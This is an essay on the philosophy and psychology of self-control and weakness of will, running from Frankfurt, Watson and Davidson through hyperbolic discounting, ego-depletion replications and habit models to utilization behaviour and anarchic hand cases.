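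Morse argues that most alleged cases of "irresistible impulse" are failures of rationality. The psychologist Richard Rogers had attributed a defect of volition to a severely depressed woman who tried to kill herself and her children to end their suffering. Morse replies that her reasoning was at fault, because she could not tell the children's suffering from her own and wrongly believed that her situation was hopeless. Similarly, a deluded man who thinks someone is about to attack him is no more compelled to strike than a police officer who correctly believes the same thing. The difference is that the deluded man's belief is irrational. Morse adds that no test can distinguish an impulse that a person could not resist from one that he did not resist. Rogers and colleagues claimed that psychiatrists could identify volitional defects, but Morse objects that their study showed only that four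 psychiatrists *believed* they could.

The difficult case is someone who thinks clearly but still gives in to a strong desire. Morse imagines a "moneyphile", a generally law-abiding person who is exceptionally greedy for money and finds a large sum she could easily steal. People would not excuse her, and there is no evidence that a compulsive gambler's desires must be stronger than hers. Morse suspects that wanting anything so badly is irrational in itself, but he admits that his reasoning may be circular.

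The strongest reply to Morse begins from that admission. If a desire is irrational merely because it is very strong, every failure of control is a failure of rationality by definition, and we learn nothing from his claim about how such people think. An addict may know exactly what the drug is doing to him, conclude correctly that he should stop, and still take it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish the capacity to recognise reasons, which this addict seems to have, from the capacity to act on them, which he seems to lack.

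The American Law Institute's insanity test makes a similar distinction. It excuses a mentally ill defendant who lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that the act was wrong or to conform to the law. Congress left the second part out of the federal test in 1984. Morse's doubts about measurement are a good reason for courts to be cautious, but an inability can be real even if nobody knows how to measure it.

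### Frankfurt's three addicts

The clear-headed addict is also the main example in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, so he needs no special acts of will of the kind Ryle attacked. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt calls it a *second-order volition* when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them. He thinks having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

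Frankfurt describes three people with the same physical addiction. One, the *unwilling addict*, hates his condition. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he takes the drug anyway. Because he has identified himself with the desire to refrain, he can meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own and that he takes it against his will.

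The *wanton* has no second-order volitions. He may also have conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt thinks that animals and very young children are wantons, and that some adults may be. When a wanton addict acts on his craving despite his other desires, he does not lose a struggle as the unwilling addict does, because he had no preference about which desire would move him.

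Frankfurt's *willing addict* is pleased to be addicted, and if his craving faded he would try to renew it. He is not free to have a different will, since the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will and is responsible for taking it. The addict resembles Locke's man in the locked room, who stays gladly although he could not leave.

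Frankfurt argues that a desire compels a person when it moves him despite his efforts to prevent it. This explains how something inside a person can be foreign to him, which Aristotle's definition of force had ruled out. Augustine had said that he was more on the side of the desires he approved, and Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires gives that remark a definite meaning. The hierarchy explains less about the dieter who eats while talking, because at that moment he may have no view about which desire should move him, although he is not a wanton in general.

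### Watson on valuing and on weakness

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority. The unwilling addict wants not to be moved by his craving, but he might be a wanton about *that* desire and not care whether it wins. Frankfurt could appeal to a third-order desire, but the same question would arise. Frankfurt had said that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thought this arbitrary, because if a decisive commitment can end the series, it could do so at the first order, and the hierarchy would not be needed.

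Watson's alternative goes back to Plato. Watson separates what people want from what they value, meaning what they judge worth doing when they think calmly about how to live. People can want things that they do not value. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though neither sees any value in doing it. In Watson's view, people act freely when their values govern what they do, and they are unfree when their desires move them independently of their values. The dieter who judges his health more important than a few nuts sides with the diet because of that judgment, without needing a further desire about his desires.

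This fits ordinary deliberation better, since people usually ask what is worth doing and seldom ask which desire they want to be moved by. But it makes people sound more principled than they are. Watson conceded in 1987 that someone can fully embrace doing something because it is fun or thrilling, even if they do not think it best. A dieter might eat the nuts for fun, thinking it a mistake but not wanting to be stopped, and it would be strange to say that an alien force had moved him.

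Watson's theory makes akrasia look much like compulsion, since in both cases a person acts on a desire against what they value. He examined the difference in *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), using the example of a woman who takes a drink. If she decides that the pleasure is worth the risk, she is reckless. If she drinks despite thinking she should not, she may be weak or acting under compulsion. The usual view is that she is weak, rather than compelled, if she could have resisted.

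Watson asks why the weak woman did not resist, if she could have. If she chose not to, he argues, she must have decided that resisting was not worth the effort, which makes her reckless rather than weak. Misjudging how much effort it would take would be a mistake, not weakness. The remaining explanation is that she, like the compulsive drinker, was unable to resist when she drank.

He concludes that the difference between them depends on a comparison with other people. The weak woman gives in to a desire that someone with normal self-control could have resisted, and she is to blame for not developing or maintaining that control. The compulsive woman gives in to a desire that would have defeated normal self-control too. Aristotle sets a similar limit in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he pardons people for yielding to pressure that nobody could withstand. On this account, compulsion depends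 partly on what a community expects of its members, as it does under Morse's test for different reasons.

Watson's argument has a gap where he considers the choice not to resist. The woman may think that she ought to make the effort and still choose not to. This objection assumes a second case of akrasia, which Watson finds puzzling, but he has not shown that it is impossible. He also needs to justify the blame, because a woman who never had a chance to learn self-control falls below the normal standard through no fault of her own.

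### Davidson's divided mind

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Donald Davidson argues that people really do act against their better judgement, and that making sense of this requires dividing the mind. His example comes from a footnote by Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and endangering walkers. He gets off, goes back to the park and puts the branch where he found it.

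The man has a reason for each thing he does. But Davidson supposes that the man also thinks the trip back is not worth the time and trouble, all things considered. If he accepts the principle that people should do what they judge best, all things considered, he violates it by going back. His desire to move the branch is a reason to return to the park. The desire also causes him to set the principle aside, but is not a reason to do so. His irrationality therefore consists in one mental state causing another without being a reason for it.

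This is not puzzling when it happens between two people. If someone grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden, the gardener's wish causes the neighbour to want a closer look, but it is not the neighbour's reason for wanting one. Davidson proposes that something similar happens within one person. In his view, the mind contains partly independent structures, each a set of beliefs and desires that fit together, and a state in one can affect a state in another without being a reason for it.

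Davidson presents this as a defence of three of Freud's ideas: that the mind has such parts, that each part can explain actions much as a whole person's beliefs and desires do, and that some relations between the parts are like relations between physical forces. Freud had studied under Charcot and later visited Bernheim at Nancy. In 1912 he used post-hypnotic suggestion to argue that an idea can be active in someone who is not aware of it. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923) he divided the mind into the id, the source of the drives; the ego, which deals with the outside world; and the superego, which judges. He compared the ego to a rider who must often guide the horse where the horse wants to go. Davidson's parts need not match these three, and they need not be unconscious, since the man on the tram may know that he is being foolish.

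Many critics object that the parts become little agents. If the structure containing the desire for the nuts has its own beliefs and pursues its own ends, it looks like a second person inside the dieter, and it is unclear which of them ate the nuts. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre had made a related objection to Freud's claim that a censor keeps certain thoughts out of consciousness. Sartre argued that the censor must recognise those thoughts to keep them out, and must also hide from itself that it knows them. The censor would then be deceiving itself, and self-deception is what Freud wanted to explain.

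Davidson had already denied that the parts of a divided mind are agents. They can overlap and share most of their beliefs, and a boundary between them marks only where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. This avoids positing a second agent in the dieter's mind. But if a boundary is only that, it cannot explain why the dieter acted on his desire, and saying that his mind is divided only restates that he acted irrationally.

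In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988), Mark Johnston held that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, even when both lie in the same part of the mind. He thinks minds contain many simple causal tendencies of this kind, such as the tendency of anxiety that something is true to produce a comforting belief that it isn't. The sight of the nuts might likewise weaken the dieter's hold on his resolution without the involvement of a separate part of the mind. Chandra Sripada later defended the division of the mind on different grounds, starting from people who succeed in resisting a desire.

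## Models of inner conflict since 1975: discounting, planners and habits

Davidson could explain an irrational act by dividing the mind into parts, and Johnston could explain the same act without doing so, partly because neither account predicts when someone will give in to a desire. In the 1970s psychologists and economists began to write models of inner conflict as equations that do predict this. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in 1975 that people can change their minds about a temptation just because it gets closer.

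### Why preferences reverse

Researchers usually write Ainslie's idea like this:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*V* is what a reward is worth to the person now, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* measures the person's impatience. Value falls with delay along a hyperbola, so the theory is called *hyperbolic discounting*.

Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a person can have either 50 units of something on day 10 or 100 units on day 12.

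| Seen from | 50 units on day 10 | 100 units on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33 |

The person prefers the larger reward at first, is indifferent on day 9 and prefers the smaller reward on day 10, although neither reward has changed. The two extra days matter more as the rewards get closer. On day 0 they raise the denominator from 11 to 13, but on day 10 they raise it from 1 to 3.

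Economists traditionally assume *exponential* discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction, *d*. The larger reward is always two days further away than the smaller one, so the ratio between their values stays at 50 to 100*d*² on every day up to day 10, and a person's preference doesn't reverse. Someone whose *d* is 0.8 always prefers to wait, because the ratio is 50 to 64, while someone whose *d* is 0.6 always prefers the smaller reward, because the ratio is 50 to 36.

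A dieter who resolves in the morning to leave the nuts alone and eats them in the evening fits the hyperbolic curve. Experiments with animals and children also tend to produce hyperbolic curves, but exponential curves fit about half of adults better when they choose between sums of money. Ainslie thinks these adults have learned to compensate for an inborn tendency. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Other researchers attribute reversals like the dieter's to appetite, since the sight and smell of food make people want it more. Ainslie replies that people also put off dull tasks and reverse their preferences about money that is months away, without any appetite involved.

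### Resolve and suppression

Ainslie describes the conflict as one between *interests*, each made up of the motives that favour a particular reward. The dieter's interest in his health prevails in the morning, but at the table his interest in the nuts takes over. Because neither interest stays in control, each has to allow for what the other will do later. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating.

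The formula shows how such a bargain could work. Suppose that the choice between 50 units now and 100 units in two days comes up every three days, ten times in all. The ten smaller rewards are together worth about 90 units now and the ten larger ones about 98, so someone who had to make all ten choices at once would wait each time. Exponential discounting gives no such advantage to making the choices together. Under the formula, though, taking the smaller reward today and the larger one on the other nine occasions is worth about 114 units, more than either. A person therefore has a reason to wait today only if they treat today's choice as evidence of how they will choose in future, so that eating the nuts tonight puts the whole diet at risk.

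Ainslie calls this *resolve*, and in 2021 he distinguished it from *suppression*, keeping oneself from reconsidering a temptation, for instance by looking away. He compares resolve to protecting an unpopular bill in a legislature by attaching it to a more popular one, and suppression to protecting it by refusing to let its opponents speak. Suppression takes effort and doesn't last long, but resolve may take no effort if the rule is clear and the person is confident of keeping it. William James's drunkard, who refuses a drink by thinking of it as "being a drunkard", is using resolve. On this account, James's effort *E* adds no force of its own, because the extra motivation comes from the future rewards the drunkard now sees as at stake.

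The evidence for resolve is thinner than the evidence for discounting. Ainslie relies partly on a thought experiment about a smoker trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, she seems to have no reason to refuse a cigarette today. If the angel instead says that she will never smoke after today, she seems to have little reason to refuse. Ainslie concludes that her choice matters to her as a precedent. The argument is persuasive for a single cigarette, which does little harm, but someone might still refuse out of disgust or because of a promise. In experiments, people became modestly more patient when they chose between whole series of small rewards.

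Ainslie also cites Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on board. Both groups have reported no urge to smoke at those times. The flight attendants are a weak example of resolve, since their employer forbids smoking. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept his distinction but argue that resolve always takes effort, and that the supposedly effortless cases are habits produced by earlier resolve. How well resistance works in daily life is also uncertain. *Willpower is overrated*, another response to Ainslie, cites some field studies in which resistance succeeded reasonably often and another in which it succeeded less than half the time.

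### The planner and the doers

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin thought that a sequence of changing preferences doesn't fully explain why people restrict their own later choices. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner knows that his preference will change, but he can't decide from that alone which to buy. He has a reason to restrict his choice at dinner only if he regards the earlier preference as the right one.

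Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, divided the person into a farsighted *planner* and a series of shortsighted *doers*. Each period has its own doer, who decides how much to spend in that period and cares about nothing else. If nothing stopped him, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it at once. The planner's satisfaction depends on that of all the doers, so the planner wants to spread the spending out. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) set out the mathematics in a working paper with the same title.

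The planner can restrain the doers by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what they enjoy, for instance by making them feel guilty about spending. Guilt leaves them free to choose but reduces their pleasure in what they buy. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner whose employee approves loans. The owner can make the employee follow a scoring formula, or let him use his judgement and reward him for good decisions.

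The planner-doer model explains why people used Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. In standard economic theory nobody gains by having fewer options, but in this model a planner gains by losing options that the doers would use badly. In an article published by Chicago Booth, Thaler applies the model to dinner guests who were pleased when he took away a bowl of cashews they had been eating. In this account, the guests' planners were relieved that their doers could no longer reach the nuts.

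Ainslie's theory can also explain Christmas clubs, because someone who expects their preference to reverse has a reason to put money out of reach beforehand. The cashew example seems to support Thaler. The guests were still eating the nuts when they were pleased to lose them, so they had conflicting preferences at the same time. But Ainslie could answer that the guests were thinking of the next twenty nuts rather than the next one.

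The planner-doer model assumes that the planner represents the person's real interests, but it does not explain what gives the planner this special authority. Watson argued that Frankfurt's higher-order desires lack the same authority. Shefrin and Thaler say only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences. But they quote with approval Donald McIntosh's stronger claim that self-control is paradoxical unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system".

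### Willpower as a fuel

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues took the idea of energy more literally, proposing that all self-control draws on one limited supply that runs down with use. They called the resulting state *ego depletion*. In their best-known experiment, published in 1998, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Those told to eat only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten biscuits.

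If this theory were right, researchers could use a person's earlier exertions to predict how much effort remained, and James's *E* would be more than a name for the outcome of a struggle. A 2010 review combined 198 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, meaning that the groups differed by 0.62 times the typical spread of scores, which is fairly large for psychology. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which can inflate such averages.

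Two large projects then tested the theory using plans registered in advance. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The effect was *d* = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Critics objected that the first task, which involved pressing a key for some words containing the letter "e" but not others, might not have tired anyone's self-control. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues used two other procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found *d* = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. When they included people their criteria excluded, the effect was significant but still only *d* = 0.08.

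These results show that the short laboratory tasks on which the theory relied do little or nothing to tire people's self-control, though other demands might still do so. Mark Muraven had also found in 2006 that expecting a demanding task reduced people's self-control on an earlier one. Saving effort for later can explain that finding, but running out of self-control cannot.

### Two controllers with the same aim

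The doers in Thaler and Shefrin's model are selfish and shortsighted. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan instead proposed two systems that aim at the same rewards and differ only in how they estimate the value of an action.

A *planning controller* works out the likely consequences of each action step by step, as a chess player does. A *habit controller* stores one number for each action in each situation, summarising how much reward usually follows, and looks it up when needed. This is a narrower sense of "habit" than usual, because the number doesn't record what the reward is.

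Planning makes good use of limited experience, but each step of looking ahead adds some inaccuracy. Looking up a stored number avoids this, but the number becomes reliable only after a lot of experience. In the model, each controller estimates its own uncertainty. The less uncertain one sets the action's value, and the animal is more likely to choose actions with higher values. Neither controller supervises the other, unlike in the supervisory model of the frontal lobes that psychologists developed in the 1980s. Julia Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, argues from this kind of winner-takes-all competition that nobody can resist their strongest desire while they have it.

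Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of control with a *devaluation test*. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain its logic through two older theories. According to Edward Tolman, animals learn what their actions lead to, so they should act differently when they no longer want the result. Edward Thorndike's theory implies that a well-learned response should continue regardless. In a typical test, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with illness, and gives it the lever again. No pellets arrive this time, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the results of pressing. A rat that presses less than before was pressing to get the pellets, while one that presses just as much is acting out of habit.

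Moderately trained rats press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing unless they have learned two different actions for two different foods. The model reproduces this exception because the rats' experience is spread over more actions, so the stored numbers stay unreliable. It also predicts that rats should be slower to form a habit of entering the food tray, the last step before the reward, because planning that step requires looking only one step ahead. Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence on this point is less persuasive.

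Brain damage can affect the two kinds of control separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, press less for devalued food even after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, keep pressing for it after only moderate training.

### A habit of leaving the nuts alone

Both eating the nuts and refusing them can become automatic, and the devaluation test can help identify either habit. If the host announces that the nuts are stale and the dieter keeps eating them while he talks, his eating is a habit in the narrow sense. Another guest may have passed up nuts for years before his doctor tells him that he is too thin and should eat them. If he still ignores the dish whenever he is distracted, his restraint is a habit in the same sense.

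The same mechanism can therefore lead a person to resist a temptation or give in to it, depending on what he has practised, so the habit controller is not a lower part of the mind bent on indulgence. A habit of restraint meets the strong standard for voluntary action while it serves an aim the person still has. The habit of the guest who is now too thin fails that standard because it works against his aims.

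Some restraint that looks like habit may depend on resolve. Ainslie points out that a driver who takes a new route to work one morning does not lose the habit of taking the old one, but a single lapse without an excuse can end a diet. If a dieter who has refused nuts a thousand times gives up his diet after eating them once, repetition was not what kept him on it.

Habits in the narrow sense have been hard to demonstrate in people. One influential study found that people who trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while people who trained for one day cut back. Later attempts did not replicate the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of food and later devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, extra training did not make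 people less responsive to the change. Those who adjusted least tended to dislike the devalued outcome less than others did, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. They may have kept pressing because they still wanted the outcome, in which case the test result reflected deliberate action rather than habit.

Limiting response time gives clearer results, at least in one kind of task. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four stimuli. One group practised for about 40 trials and another for 4,000 over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two stimuli. When people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice made the old responses more often, but the difference disappeared when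 they had more than 600 milliseconds. The old habit seems to have remained ready even when people had time to override it.

However, a dieter who refuses nuts has to withhold a response rather than replace it with another. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared these two demands. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants learned whether to "phone" or "cycle to" each of four organisations. In the final test they had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

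For 28 participants, the correct responses to two organisations had switched. They made the old responses about 28 percentage points less often at the longest preparation time than at the shortest. The other 29 had to stop responding to organisations that led to a devalued outcome. They managed this on about 83 per cent of trials at the shortest preparation time and did no better with more time, though they made slightly fewer slips with more time on a measure that adjusted for how readily they responded in general. This is weak support for the idea that people eat from a dish because habit acts before planning can stop it. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that it is unclear how the two systems interact when people have to act quickly.

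### One evaluator or two

A model can predict behaviour well without describing real parts of the mind. Ainslie's formula produces a reversal of preference with a single method of valuing rewards, but two exponential systems can also produce one. Suppose that a "hot" system multiplies a reward's value by 0.3 for each day of delay, a "cool" system multiplies it by 0.9, and the person acts on the average of the two. On day 0, the 50 units due on day 10 are worth 8.7 and the 100 units due on day 12 are worth 14.1. On day 10 they are worth 50 and 45, so the preference reverses, although neither system would produce a reversal by itself. An observer who saw only the two choices could not tell whether the person had one system or two.

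More choices at other delays might show which curve fits better, but a better fit would not show that two separate mechanisms produce the choices. The brain-damage experiments are stronger evidence, because damage to one region removes one kind of control and leaves the other largely intact. But Daw and colleagues call strict separation between the controllers a simplification, because the brain regions involved are closely connected.

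Even if the two controllers are real, they do not correspond to the two sides of the dieter's struggle. He may reach for the nuts out of habit or because he has planned all day to eat them, and he may refuse them out of habit or after thinking about his health. The rat experiments are evidence for two ways of estimating what an action is worth, and both his craving and his resolution could depend on either.

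## Patients and laboratory experiments since 1983: action set off by cues and orders

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who picked up and used almost any object within reach without being asked. He called this *utilization behaviour*. Their frontal lobes were damaged, and they seemed to have lost whatever allows most people to see a dish of nuts without eating from it. Researchers have since looked for that capacity in other patients. They have also studied healthy people who moved when they liked, when someone ordered them to, or after reading words meant to influence them without their noticing.

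### A jug, a candle and a box of matches

Jarry, Le Gall and colleagues (2017) describe Lhermitte's test in *Les phénomènes de dépendance à l'environnement*. He put everyday objects in a patient's hands, such as a glass and a jug of water or a candle and a box of matches. He gave no instructions and answered no questions. The patients used the objects, and did so competently. If matches fell out of the box, a patient might put them back before lighting one.

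When Lhermitte asked patients why they had used the objects, most gave the plausible reason that he must have wanted them to, since he had handed them over. He then told them not to do it again. Most could repeat this instruction later, but they used the objects anyway. Nearly a hundred people without brain damage took the same test, and none used the objects. They had trouble explaining the examiner's behaviour, and usually guessed that he was testing the sensitivity of their palms.

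Many of the patients also imitated Lhermitte. When he gave a military salute, crossed himself or said he preferred winter to summer, they did the same. In 1986 Lhermitte and two colleagues reported on 40 patients who imitated and 35 who used objects. One or both behaviours appeared in 96 per cent of the 29 patients whose damage was confined to the frontal lobes. In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), Lhermitte had proposed that the frontal lobes normally inhibit the parietal lobes, which respond to what a person sees and touches. He argued that frontal damage removes this inhibition and leaves the patient dependent on the surroundings.

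Lhermitte next took two patients out of the examination room. *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986) describes how they behaved in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, an apartment and a gift shop. They acted as though each place contained an order to respond to it. When Lhermitte described his own home as a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. He called this behavior the *environmental dependency syndrome*. The two patients lost their autonomy in different ways, which he attributed to their personalities.

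Nobody moves the patients' hands or threatens them, so these acts are not forced. Lhermitte thought the acts were voluntary because patients refused some objects, as when a man declined to use a make-up kit. Most later researchers have called the behaviour automatic. The refusals do not settle the question, because the man may have decided against the make-up, or a lifelong habit of not using any may have blocked the response. The patients' explanations do not settle it either, because people also explain acts they did not decide on, like the hypnotised woman who shot a doctor and then complained about his treatment.

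### Doing what the doctor seems to want

The test has an obvious weakness, because someone silently handed a candle and matches by a doctor could reasonably guess that the doctor wants the candle lit. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, therefore gave tasks to a patient with damage low on the inner surface of both frontal lobes and did not draw his attention to the objects lying nearby. He still picked them up and used them, most often in the short gaps between tasks. He did so more during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands.

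Shallice and colleagues called this *incidental* utilization, and used *induced* for behaviour that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure. Incidental use is much better evidence that a cue triggered the act, because the patient has little reason to think anyone wants it. Induced use may be closer to obeying an order the patient has inferred.

Some patients have trouble rejecting whatever an examiner proposes. Jarry and colleagues describe one who was asked the age of the headteacher of a school with 2,537 pupils and 10 supervisors. He divided 2,537 by 10 and rejected the answer as far too high. He then multiplied 10 by 4, "for the legs and arms", divided 2,537 by the result and settled on 63.4. Another patient had to put cards describing the steps of changing a tyre in order, and one of the cards read "ask for the bill". He kept it in and explained that he would ask the mechanic for the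 bill at the end. Both men checked that their answers were plausible without questioning the task itself.

Incidental use also seems to be rare after damage to one part of the brain. In *Utilization behavior*, Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010) introduced a third procedure, in which patients describe an everyday activity while the examiner uncovers objects in front of them. *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena* then compared all three methods in 60 patients. Of the 30 with frontal damage, 12 showed utilization with the new procedure and three with Lhermitte's. No patient in any group showed it with the incidental method.

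*Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reports that one group observed incidental use of objects in 66 per cent of patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly alters behaviour, though an earlier group had found no utilization in frontotemporal dementia. It also reports that Lhermitte saw imitation or utilization in 18 of 60 psychiatric inpatients, all of whom had major depression, so the behaviour is not a sure sign of a frontal lesion.

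### How Norman and Shallice explain it

Shallice interpreted his patient with a model that he and Donald Norman had developed in the early 1980s. Its basic units are *schemas*, learned routines such as reaching for a cup or striking a match. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when the person sees something that normally goes with the routine. Schemas that need the same hand or the same attention inhibit one another, so a strongly activated schema weakens the others. Norman and Shallice called this competition *contention scheduling*. When a schema's activation passes a threshold, it controls behaviour until the routine is finished or another schema displaces it. In the model, this process is enough to control most everyday action.

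The competition can give the wrong result when a situation is new or dangerous, or when a person has to overcome a strong habit or a temptation. A second mechanism, the *supervisory attentional system*, then adds activation to some schemas and inhibits others. The competition continues with the new activation levels, so the system affects movement only indirectly.

Suppose a schema needs an activation of 10 to run. Seeing the nuts gives "reach and eat" 12, while the dieter's resolution gives "leave them alone" only 7, so without supervision he eats. If the supervisory system adds 6 to the second schema, that schema reaches 13, enough to push the first below the threshold. The extra 6 plays the same role as James's effort *E*, but Norman and Shallice located supervision mainly in the frontal lobes, where an injury might remove it.

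The model predicts two opposite failures after such an injury. If no schema is strongly activated, the objects the patient sees will trigger one, and he will use them. If one schema is already dominant, he will have trouble stopping it and will repeat the old action when the task changes. The model also fits the timing of the incidental acts. A task that occupies the eyes and hands keeps its own schemas active, but between tasks no other schema competes with those triggered by the objects on the desk.

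Damage to a single supervisory system less easily explains why some patients use objects but do well on other tests of control, since it should impair all these abilities. In the comparison of 60 patients, environmental dependency was unrelated to scores on tests of planning and inhibition, and the researchers favoured a social explanation. Glyn Humphreys and colleagues divided the failure into two parts after studying a man with carbon monoxide poisoning, whom Iaccarino and colleagues discuss as F.K. He failed to give his current task priority over other things he had in mind, and he could not inhibit an irrelevant response once it was active. A patient might have one problem without the other.

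Adding activation is a simple operation, so the model doesn't require a small person in the head who knows about the diet and corrects the mistakes of the rest, though the word "supervisory" can also suggest one. But the model doesn't explain how the system detects that the diet matters at this moment.

### A hand that acts against its owner's wishes

Patients with utilization behaviour accept what they do. One may put on a pair of spectacles in front of him and then a second pair on top. *Sense of agency in health and disease* says that such patients offer superficial reasons if challenged. People with an *anarchic hand* are usually horrified by what it does. In The Psychologist (2005), the neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala describes taking a patient, Mrs GP, to dinner with her family. To her dismay, her left hand picked up leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. In a passage quoted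 in Mind Hacks' *Anarchic hand* (2006), the hand then grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking while she was begging it not to embarrass her any more. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell on the floor.

*Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a fifteen-year-old girl who had to buy a ham in a supermarket because her left hand would not let go of it. When she opened a door with her right hand, her left hand would push it shut. She had injured the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

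A widely used explanation, summarised in *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes two systems that prepare movement. The premotor cortex, on the outer side of the brain, prepares responses to things in the surroundings. The supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, prepares movements that the person initiates and inhibits the outer system. If an injury weakens that inhibition on one side, the opposite hand responds to whatever is nearby. Iaccarino and colleagues mention a patient with a stroke in the supplementary motor areas of both hemispheres. He used objects with both hands, and the doctors who reported the case called this a "double anarchic hand".

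Laplane (2001) describes patients with the opposite loss, who start almost nothing by themselves. One had been an active businessman until a wasp sting led to brain damage. Afterwards he did almost nothing all day, which surprised him but did not bore him. He could still play bridge at a high level when other people prompted him. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his hand.

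| Main site of damage | Typical behaviour | How patients regard it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and inner frontal lobes | Use nearby objects with either hand | Accept it and give reasons |
| Supplementary motor area on one side | The opposite hand grasps and uses things | Say it is against their will |
| Corpus callosum | One hand, usually the left, interferes with the other | Say it is against their will |
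| Parietal lobe | An arm floats upwards or moves without purpose | Often say the arm feels strange |
| Basal ganglia, deep in the brain | Start very little, but act well when prompted | Show little concern |

These associations are loose. In *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand: a longitudinal study*, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed that damage to the corpus callosum alone causes a short-lived disorder, which becomes chronic only if the inner frontal lobe is also damaged. But Pacella and colleagues examined a 71-year-old woman, BG, who had several symptoms that are more common after frontal damage, although her stroke was towards the back of the brain. In 2025 *Anarchy in the brain* compared three patients and found no area of grey matter damaged in all three. They shared damage to connections between and within the hemispheres. The disorder may therefore come from lost communication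 between regions rather than damage to any one region.

Mrs GP's case poses a problem for Aristotle's account of forced action. He held that a person acts under force only if something external moves them against their impulse, and nothing external moved her hand. Yet she neither wanted the fish bones nor chose to eat them, so nobody would say she ate them voluntarily.

Mrs GP's case differs from the dieter's because the dieter wants the nuts, while Mrs GP reported no desire for fish bones that her better judgement failed to control. Her injury shows that the brain can organise a skilled movement towards an object without the person wanting it. This is not enough to prove Plato's claim that the mind is divided, or to show that each of her hands acted for a different part of it.

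### Moving whenever one likes

Researchers have tried to separate cued from self-chosen movements in healthy people by asking participants either to press the button indicated by a light or to press whichever they like. Self-chosen movements usually produce more activity in the inner frontal lobe. Cued movements can also be quicker. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Andrew Welchman and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people race to press a row of buttons, and those reacting to an opponent's start completed the movement about 21 milliseconds faster than those who started first.

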